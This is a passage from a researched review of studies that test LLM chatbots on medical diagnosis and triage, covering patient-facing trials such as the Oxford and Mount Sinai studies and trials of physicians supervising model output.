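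Most models seldom recovered from a poor first diagnosis, but the best ones usually did. Claude Opus 4.5, which Rao's team had also tested, corrected all six of its early errors, and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight. Qwen3 Next 80b, a smaller open model, corrected one of 14. These samples are small, but they suggest that failure to revise a wrong first answer isn't inherent to LLMs.

Braitsch and colleagues suggest that models perform worse as a conversation gets longer, partly because they miss important facts in the middle of the text. That may be true of some models, but in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini performed only slightly worse when it received a case in pieces.

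Braitsch and colleagues also compare the models' mistakes to those of novice doctors, but their results include no doctors' scores. In the simulated hospital record that Ferber and colleagues used, the AI requested only about half of the relevant procedures, but the physicians requested even fewer. The AI had additional software for finding and using information, which a patient's chatbot may lack.

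Not all later results show differential diagnosis to be the weak stage. *AI Consilium* (2026), an October benchmark, asked models for the kind of second opinion that a panel of specialists would give. Of 3,040 reports, 80.9% received the top mark for differential diagnosis. The reports lost more marks on their final conclusions and on safety, which reverses the order that Rao and colleagues found. Graders judged the quality of each differential without requiring it to match a fixed list, and requests for a second opinion usually come with extensive records. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that models can write a sound differential from ample information than that they can do so from a few lines.

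## What happens when patients consult chatbots alone

Succi's warning applies most directly to people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms and then decide what to do without consulting a clinician. This is already common in the United States.

### How many people ask, and why

In a poll by KFF, a US health policy research group, 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). In a West Health–Gallup poll from late 2025, about a quarter had used an AI tool this way in the past 30 days (AP, 2026). By OpenAI's own count, 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day (Axios, *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, 2026).

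Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). A quarter of all adults had used a chatbot to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor. Adults had also used chatbots for help with laboratory results (20%) or with a subject they felt uncomfortable talking about (18%).

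Speed was the most common motive in both surveys. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* notes that 41% of users in KFF's poll also said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. KFF found that smaller groups had trouble getting care, with 19% citing the cost of seeing a provider and 18% the lack of a regular one.

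The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year. But among those who had used AI for advice about physical health, about 42% never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* (2026). Many of them presumably didn't need to, such as someone who asked about a blister that then healed, but the polls can't show how many should have seen a doctor.

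### What the written cases leave out

Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan whom AP interviewed, asks ChatGPT instead of her doctor about symptoms from her weight-loss injections. She chooses which symptoms to mention and how to describe them. If she leaves out that a pain came on suddenly, ChatGPT can't take that into account unless it asks her.

The cases that Rao and colleagues used had no such gaps, and nobody had to act on the model's reply. A patient at home has to find the important part of an answer that may be long, decide whether to believe it, and act on it. If any of these steps goes wrong, a model that does well on written cases may be little help.

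Patients also often have a different question. Davis may need to know whether to wait, book an appointment or go to hospital more than she needs a full list of possible causes. Clinicians call this decision triage, and Rao and colleagues did not score it as a separate task.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues included members of the public in their experiment. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford, and *Nature Medicine* published the trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, on 9 February 2026.

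Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the scenarios and listed the conditions that could explain them. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The scenario also described his studies and medical history, so participants had to work out which details were relevant.

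The team randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted chatbots, each running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and could send as many messages as they liked. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant dealt with one or two scenarios, naming the conditions they had considered and choosing a course of action. The team collected 600 responses from each group.

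The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and searched the participants' conversations for any relevant condition the chatbot had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
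| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of responses and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often but was significantly better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which would put its success rate a little below half. The abstract's phrase "no better than the control group" therefore understates how poorly chatbot users did at naming conditions. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were.

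### Where the right answers got lost

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full text, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. Participants' final answers included one less than 35% of the time, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Bean told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that people "don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model", which explains part of the overall drop.

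Some of that second loss may come from how the team asked the question. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions behind their decision, while any mention in the conversation counted for the chatbot. But participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

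To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but nine never did. Several participants mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which led the chatbot to give narrow answers. One seemed to withhold a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it.

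The chatbots made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the chatbot started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as it received more details. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, which in one case was "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot told a British participant to call an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency line.

In the most serious example, two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean told Riddle that only the first had described the headache as the worst they had ever had. Doctors learn to ask about this, but a patient may not know that it matters.

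Better communication would have helped less with deciding what to do. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who gave the model every detail and followed its advice exactly would still have been wrong more than 40% of the time.

### How far the trial applies to newer chatbots

The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when the trial came out in February 2026. None was a reasoning model. OpenAI made this objection to Riddle and said it had since addressed some of the concerns. According to Axios, the company also says its GPT-5 models are more likely to ask users follow-up questions. Such questions should help when users give incomplete descriptions, but they wouldn't necessarily help people recognise which of the chatbot's suggestions to take seriously.

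Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but said it was unclear whether real users would benefit. They had good reason to be cautious, because neither of the two substitutes they tried for human participants predicted how real users performed. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. When an LLM played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and it had trouble with different scenarios than they did.

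A higher benchmark score therefore can't show how well the public would do with a current chatbot. Repeating the trial could answer that question and would not cost much. Participants were paid £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total.

The trial was also limited because its participants were acting, without the fear or pain of a real illness, and newer models won't change that. Fear might make a real patient describe symptoms less clearly, but a real patient can also check whether their neck is stiff when a chatbot asks, while a participant could only look back at the script. The clinic study of Google's AMIE involved real patients, but they had already booked a visit and a physician was watching.

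### The ChatGPT Health study

Two weeks after the Oxford trial, *Nature Medicine* published a test of a much newer product, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched in January. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York conducted the test. According to Mount Sinai's release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), it was the first independent safety evaluation of the product. Mount Sinai also says there that ChatGPT Health has about 40 million users a day, but that figure is for ChatGPT as a whole, and Axios had published it two days before ChatGPT Health launched.

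The study tested ChatGPT Health on 60 scenarios written by clinicians, not on real patients. The scenarios covered 21 specialties, and three physicians used the guidelines of 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was. ChatGPT Health had to recommend one of four actions: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately. The researchers ran each scenario in 16 versions, for a total of 960 answers, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as a lack of insurance.

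ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending slower care than the physicians thought necessary. It did well with textbook emergencies. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it sent the hypothetical patients with stroke, meningitis and severe allergic reactions to hospital. It did badly with worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that a lack of insulin can cause. In one asthma scenario, its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting.

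It also made the opposite mistake, telling 64% of patients who only needed to rest at home to do more, such as book an appointment. That wastes money and a doctor's time but is much less dangerous. A more serious problem was that the banner directing people to a suicide crisis line appeared in only four of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior researcher, said the banner appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they intended to hurt themselves.

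OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations in ChatGPT don't usually go that way. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that real conversations were unlikely to go better, since patients give less complete information than clinicians do. The Oxford trial supports them on that point. However, ChatGPT can normally ask questions, which it was not allowed to do under the Mount Sinai prompt.

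### What the 52% consists of

The 52% rests on only a few cases, even though the study collected 960 answers. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the data released by the Mount Sinai team and found that only four of the 60 scenarios had the emergency department as the sole correct answer. Two described asthma and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, and one scenario in each pair included test results or measurements.

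ChatGPT Health gave 64 answers, one for each of 16 versions of four scenarios, and 33 of them recommended care that was too slow. It under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 answers but diabetic ketoacidosis, the failure that news reports often mentioned, in only five of 32. The strokes and allergic reactions that it handled well evidently didn't count towards the under-triage rate, presumably because the answer key also accepted a less urgent choice for them.

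The right answer for asthma is also open to dispute. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. One physician's opinion against that of three who had consulted guidelines doesn't show that the answer key is wrong. But if the key is too strict for asthma, most of the 52% disappears.

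### Changing the form of the question

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested OpenAI's objection. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they are based, so they gave the 60 scenarios to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the Mount Sinai prompt, the chatbot had to answer with one of four letters and use only the information in the message. The team first ran that prompt unchanged. They then rewrote the scenarios in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, testing each change alone and both together.

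The format made little difference across all 60 scenarios, with 79% to 84% of answers in the acceptable range, but it made a large difference in the four emergencies.

| Share of answers on the four emergencies scored as under-triage | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's wording | 17% | 35% |
| A patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

The most natural format produced the worst score, the opposite of what one would expect from OpenAI's objection. But the advice was better than its score. For diabetic ketoacidosis without test results, the models told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones (the acids that build up) immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check them. Two LLMs acting as judges scored only the main recommendation, so they classified this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours".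 Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage fell into that category rather than a slower one.

An earlier version of the paper went further and blamed the format rather than the models, based on a smaller experiment with 17 of the team's own scenarios. For an asthma attack, three of five models chose the letter for emergency care at most six times in 25, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when they could answer freely. The team withdrew the claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance after the larger experiment with the original scenarios suggested the opposite. Format can evidently raise or lower a score, so a single figure such as 52% is a poor estimate of how often real users get dangerous advice.

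About 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or report. A physician reviewed 23 of the free-text answers and rated 20 as safe. That rating depends on the patient reading the whole answer, owning a glucose meter or realising what follows from not having one, and going to hospital if the reading is bad. Such conditional advice may be medically sound but hard for a frightened patient to follow. In the Oxford trial, people often failed to include even the name of a condition from the conversation in their final answer.

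Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment would let a model ask questions and receive scripted replies before anyone scores its advice. Until someone runs it, OpenAI's complaint about the test's design has some support, but there is little evidence that ChatGPT Health triages emergencies safely in ordinary conversation.

### The case for letting patients use them

Robert Wachter, who expects physicians aided by AI to provide the best care, told Riddle that he encourages patients to use chatbots. He argued that care is expensive and hard to get, and that a chatbot's advice is much better than nothing and "better than what you would get from your second cousin".

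Neither *Nature Medicine* study contradicts him, because neither compared chatbots with having no information at all. The Oxford control group could search the web, and it chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that switching from a search engine to a chatbot makes people better or worse at that decision. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared ChatGPT Health with physicians' judgement, not with what patients would have decided by themselves. Someone it told to see a doctor within two days might otherwise have gone to hospital at once or waited a week.

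The Oxford trial also gives some reassurance about the common fear that cautious chatbots will send too many healthy people to clinics. Participants who used a chatbot did not rate their scenarios as significantly more urgent than the control group did. That result may not hold for ChatGPT Health, which often recommended appointments to people who didn't need them.

About half of surveyed users of chatbots for health said the information was really helpful, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of chatbot health users say the information they get* (2026). KFF found that most AI users are confident they can tell true information from false. The Oxford participants' record in choosing among a chatbot's suggestions gives little support for that confidence. People may also find an answer helpful without learning whether it was right.

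There are reports of chatbots both helping and harming patients. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper report that ChatGPT explained a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. A Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in his lung nearly killed him. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, alleges that ChatGPT gave her dangerous advice. No court had tested either allegation at the time of the reporting, and even proven cases would be little evidence of how often such things happen. With 40 million people asking every day, a one-in-a-million outcome, good or bad, would occur about 40 times a day.

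### What the Mass General Brigham study implies for symptom checking

Rao and colleagues found that models do worst before test results arrive, and a patient at home rarely has any. In the triage replication, models also did worse without measurements such as vital signs or laboratory values. When the patient's message included them, 84.7% of the models' free-text answers were in the acceptable range, compared with 72.6% when it contained only symptoms and history. Without measurements, the judges' verdicts of under-triage rose from 34 to 103, while verdicts of over-triage rose only from 76 to 94, so missing information made the models more likely to err towards too little care.

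The models in Rao's study also got about a quarter of the differential diagnosis decisions wrong, so a chatbot is a poor tool for ruling out a condition. If a chatbot's reply about chest tightness doesn't mention the heart, a heart problem is still possible.

An imperfect list of possible diagnoses can still lead to the right decision, so the 80% failure rate does not mean that a chatbot gives bad advice to four patients in five. If a chatbot leaves out asthma but sends a breathless patient to the emergency department, the omission does little harm, because the doctors there will draw up their own list.

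Chatbots can also diagnose well but triage poorly. In the Oxford trial, the models working alone nearly always named a relevant condition but chose the wrong course of action more than 40% of the time. Even a perfect score on the MSD cases would therefore not have shown that a chatbot was safe to use for deciding whether to stay at home.

The physician supervision the researchers call for also works poorly for patients who consult chatbots alone, because many of the people in KFF's poll never followed up with a professional. For someone alone at home, the call for supervision amounts to advice to see a doctor before acting on the chatbot's answer. People who turned to the chatbot because they couldn't afford a doctor will find that advice hard to follow.

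### What physicians advise

Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers on the *Science* study, discourages people from using chatbots to triage emergencies. He told Riddle that a good time to use one is just before or just after seeing a doctor. Beforehand, it can help a patient learn about their condition and make better use of a short appointment. Afterwards, it can help them understand what the doctor said. Although the models' diagnoses greatly impressed Rodman, his advice on this point is much the same as Succi's.

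The Mount Sinai researchers say people with chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state should seek care directly instead of consulting a chatbot, as should anyone whose symptoms are getting worse. For thoughts of self-harm, they recommend the 988 crisis line in the United States or an emergency department.

For less urgent questions, the wording can affect the answer. Naheed Ali, a Florida physician, gave Tanatarova the example of someone who types that they are always tired and asks which supplements would help. They will probably get a list of vitamins and may not be told about anaemia, sleep apnoea or depression. Ali suggests asking for a range of possible causes, the warning signs that mean it is time to seek care, and sources. Judging by the Oxford conversations, it may also help to say how suddenly a symptom began and how bad it is compared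 with any before, even if the chatbot doesn't ask.

Ali also warns against stopping, changing or doubling a medicine on a chatbot's advice without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor. Chatbots can also misread photos. Andrew Elnazir, a dentist, told Tanatarova that some patients arrive expecting a lot of dental work because a chatbot mistook a stain for a cavity. Rodman's remark to Riddle that there are "no downsides to better understanding your health" is true only if the chatbot's explanation is right.

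Patients who consult a chatbot should tell their doctor. Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, reports that Jordan Dale, the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, wants patients to show him the conversation. Reading what the patient typed can help a doctor notice what they left out. Benton also notes that consumer chatbots can fall outside HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records held by hospitals and insurers. However, OpenAI told Axios, for *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), that it keeps ChatGPT Health data separate from other chats and does not train its models on it.

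## Does a reviewing physician catch the errors?

The call for supervision assumes that a physician's review makes a model's answer safer. Four things must hold for that to be true.

To catch errors, the physician needs enough time to think the case through and enough information to judge the answer. A doctor who has examined a breathless patient knows whether the legs are swollen, but a doctor who approves drafted messages may have only the text the model had. The physician also needs the skill to notice an error, which in a differential diagnosis often means noticing that a condition is missing. They must also be willing to overrule a model that may be right more often than they are.

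Most experiments allow plenty of time and give the physician and the model the same text, so they mainly test skill and willingness.

### The 2024 trial

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. They randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources and the other half to use only their usual sources. Andrew Parsons was on the team, as were Adam Rodman and Jonathan Chen, who later helped lead the *Science* study.

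For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored all of these answers without knowing which group had written them.

Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a plausible range from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

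Access to GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did. The physicians may have used it badly. The researchers had refined their prompt before testing GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians wrote theirs unaided, and 14 of the 50 had used such a model at most once. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial tested neither explanation. GPT-4's 92% is also uncertain, because it comes from only three runs through the six cases.

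The physicians in this study could consult GPT-4 or ignore it. Nobody asked them to approve an answer it had already written, so the study also did not quite test supervision.

### Later trials

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same six cases and scoring method with 70 US clinicians, but changed how they worked with the model. Clinicians pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4, so they needed little skill at writing prompts. One group saw the model's answers first. The other group answered alone, then pasted in their answers, and the model listed where these agreed and disagreed with its own.

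All 58 physicians who completed a trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had received training in AI. The training lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise a model's mistakes, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore whose researchers led the trial. Half the physicians could then use GPT-4o.

| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
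|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (clinician first) | 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results |
| Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above physicians with the model |

The design of Everett's chatbot probably helped, but no group used an ordinary chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the design. The 75% comes from the initial answers of the group that saw the model's opinion second, so part of that group's improvement may have come from taking another look at the case. A second look can't explain the other group's 85%, because those clinicians saw the model's opinion from the start.

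Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first also scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who gave their own first. This counts against the common-sense advice that a doctor should form a view before looking at the model's. But the model was accurate on these cases, and the result might reverse with a model that was often wrong. In the clinician-first version, the researchers instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. That would make the model less likely to expose a clinician's mistake.

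Both groups in the Pakistani trial had the training, so the trial measured what access to GPT-4o added for trained physicians. It did not measure the effect of training, although people often cite the result as a reason to train physicians. The physicians without GPT-4o also scored very low, which left far more room for improvement than in the American trials.

Other trials also found that models help. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* randomised 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands and found that access to GPT-4o improved their performance on written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 US physicians on the management cases that Brodeur and colleagues later reused. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models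 for Personalized Surgical Care*. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied conditions closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in about half of them an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. Without it, the doctors could not look anything up, which tilted the comparison in the AI's favor. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

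So physicians often do better with a model than without one. That is a good reason to give them access, but it doesn't establish that adding a physician makes a model safer. In the American and Pakistani trials, the model alone had the highest average score on written diagnostic cases, although in Everett's trial its lead over the assisted clinicians could be due to chance.

### Clinicians who ignore good advice

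The largest of these trials, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, involved real patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an LLM built into the medical record. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often do the work that doctors do elsewhere. They saw 9,691 patients in the trial, which ran from April to July 2025.

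Experts rated the written diagnoses and treatment plans as better when clinicians had the model, but patients didn't clearly benefit within 14 days. Treatment failed in that time for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but that difference could be due to chance.

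The model also issued red alerts for anything in the record that it flagged as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, their usual mistake was presumably to follow too little of it.

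Here the model checked the clinician, the reverse of what Succi proposes, but the clinician still had to decide whose judgement to trust. Radiologists have shown a similar reluctance. At a conference summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one measure, yet giving them its results did not improve their average accuracy. His team found that the radiologists gave its output too little weight.

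Reviewers who distrust every answer will catch many errors, but they will also reject a lot of good advice.

### When the advice is wrong

The most direct test of automation bias with a chatbot is a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Researchers gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

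Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some bad advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. The group that received some bad advice also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, by about 18 points. These averages appear to cover all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the bad advice lowered scores only on the other three cases, it lowered them by about 28 points.

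AI errors still misled these physicians despite their training, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI. In the earlier Pakistani trial, physicians without a model scored only 42.6%. If the cases were of similar difficulty, physicians given partly wrong advice may still have done better than they would have with none.

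Experience offers some protection, judging by a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Real products are wrong much less often, and no patient's care depended on the readings, so the drop may be smaller in practice.

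An AI can also mislead by leaving something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined cases with cancers that an AI had missed. They detected a median of 71% of these cancers unaided, but 39% when they read the same cases with the AI. The study was small and dealt with images, but it is relevant to Succi's worry about a condition being left off the list. A reviewer may find it easier to strike out a wrong diagnosis than to think of one that the model omitted.

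One popular remedy is to have the model cite its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

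Citations made both good and bad advice more persuasive. When a physician had started with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, so those CORA had already persuaded might have read the citation more generously.

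*AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

Wrong advice does less damage overall when it is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI that helps pathologists read tissue samples. Across 5,264 assisted readings, 9.1% changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 0.6% became less accurate. The researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error was met in 0.2%. This result is much more reassuring than that of the mammography experiment, but neither applies directly to a chatbot's differential diagnosis, where errors are common and harder to check than a mark on an image.

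### Whether physicians lose their skill

A physician can notice an error only if they could have worked out the case reasonably well without the model. Succi told Healthcare Innovation that he worries about "de-skilling", in which even experienced physicians get worse at procedures and at reading and writing notes after just months of relying on AI.

He may have been thinking of evidence from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor withdraws the camera. In a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The plausible range for the drop was 1.6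 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was not a randomised trial, and other things changed during it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that a doctor with more than 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months. A change of habit seems more likely, such as watching the screen less closely after getting used to the software's prompts. Either would leave patients worse off, but doctors can change a habit faster than they can relearn a skill.

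A later study did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors did better with the software and returned roughly to their earlier level without it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

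The result for experienced doctors makes a drop as large as the Polish study's main estimate unlikely, although the two teams counted different growths. But AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's findings a "reassuring signal" of learning.

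These results don't carry over easily to diagnosis with a language model. Finding polyps takes constant visual attention, while a differential diagnosis requires a doctor to recall conditions and weigh them against the patient's findings. Diagnostic skills might fade more slowly than polyp detection, or a doctor who lets a chatbot draft every differential might stop practising them altogether. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, so deskilling from chatbots is plausible but has not been measured directly.

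A decline in doctors' ability to check the model would be hard to notice, because their results with it could stay good. Sánchez suggests auditing how well clinicians perform without AI. Students may never acquire the skill of checking the model. Succi, who sits on the board of a Boston medical school, described a push to limit students' use of LLMs, much as teachers set mathematics tests without a calculator.

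### Whether review can lower accuracy

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and their co-authors cite two reviews for their claim that physicians can make a good AI's results worse, according to Medical Economics. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physician-AI teams did not outperform AI alone.

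They blame this partly on distrust of advice from algorithms, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts. The results from the Kenyan alerts and Rajpurkar's radiologists are consistent with that explanation.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*. Reviewers rescue a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoil a share *s* of its right ones. Review improves accuracy only if

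*r*(1 − *p*) > *sp*

This can be applied to real physicians using the counts that Chanda and colleagues published. The counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), while physicians were right in 82.6% after seeing its answers, so they would have done better on these questions by accepting every answer. Physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 that it got right.

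If a model is right seven times in eight, review improves its accuracy only when reviewers are more than seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. These physicians were only about three times as likely, since they corrected 34% of wrong answers and changed 10% of right ones to wrong ones. At the same rates, they would have raised the accuracy of a model that was right 67% of the time, as o1 was with emergency patients at triage, to about 71%. Whether review helps therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the reviewer. If Rao's team is right that models are poor at differential diagnosis, supervision is more useful there than Emanuel's argument suggests.

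This calculation is a limited guide to patient care. The questions were multiple choice and came from published sets that may have been in the model's training data. The physicians also had no patient to examine, and an examination is one of the main things a reviewer can contribute. Emanuel and his co-authors compare medicine to chess, where computers now beat teams of people and computers. But both sides in chess can see the whole board, while a doctor can gather information the model doesn't have, for example by pressing on the patient's abdomen or asking a daughter whether her father is usually this confused.

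Even on written cases, physicians sometimes notice things a model misses. In the Pakistani trial of GPT-4o, physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, told LUMS that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors the AI seemed to have missed. Those cases are hard to identify, however, and a reviewer who overrules the model in the wrong ones loses the benefit.

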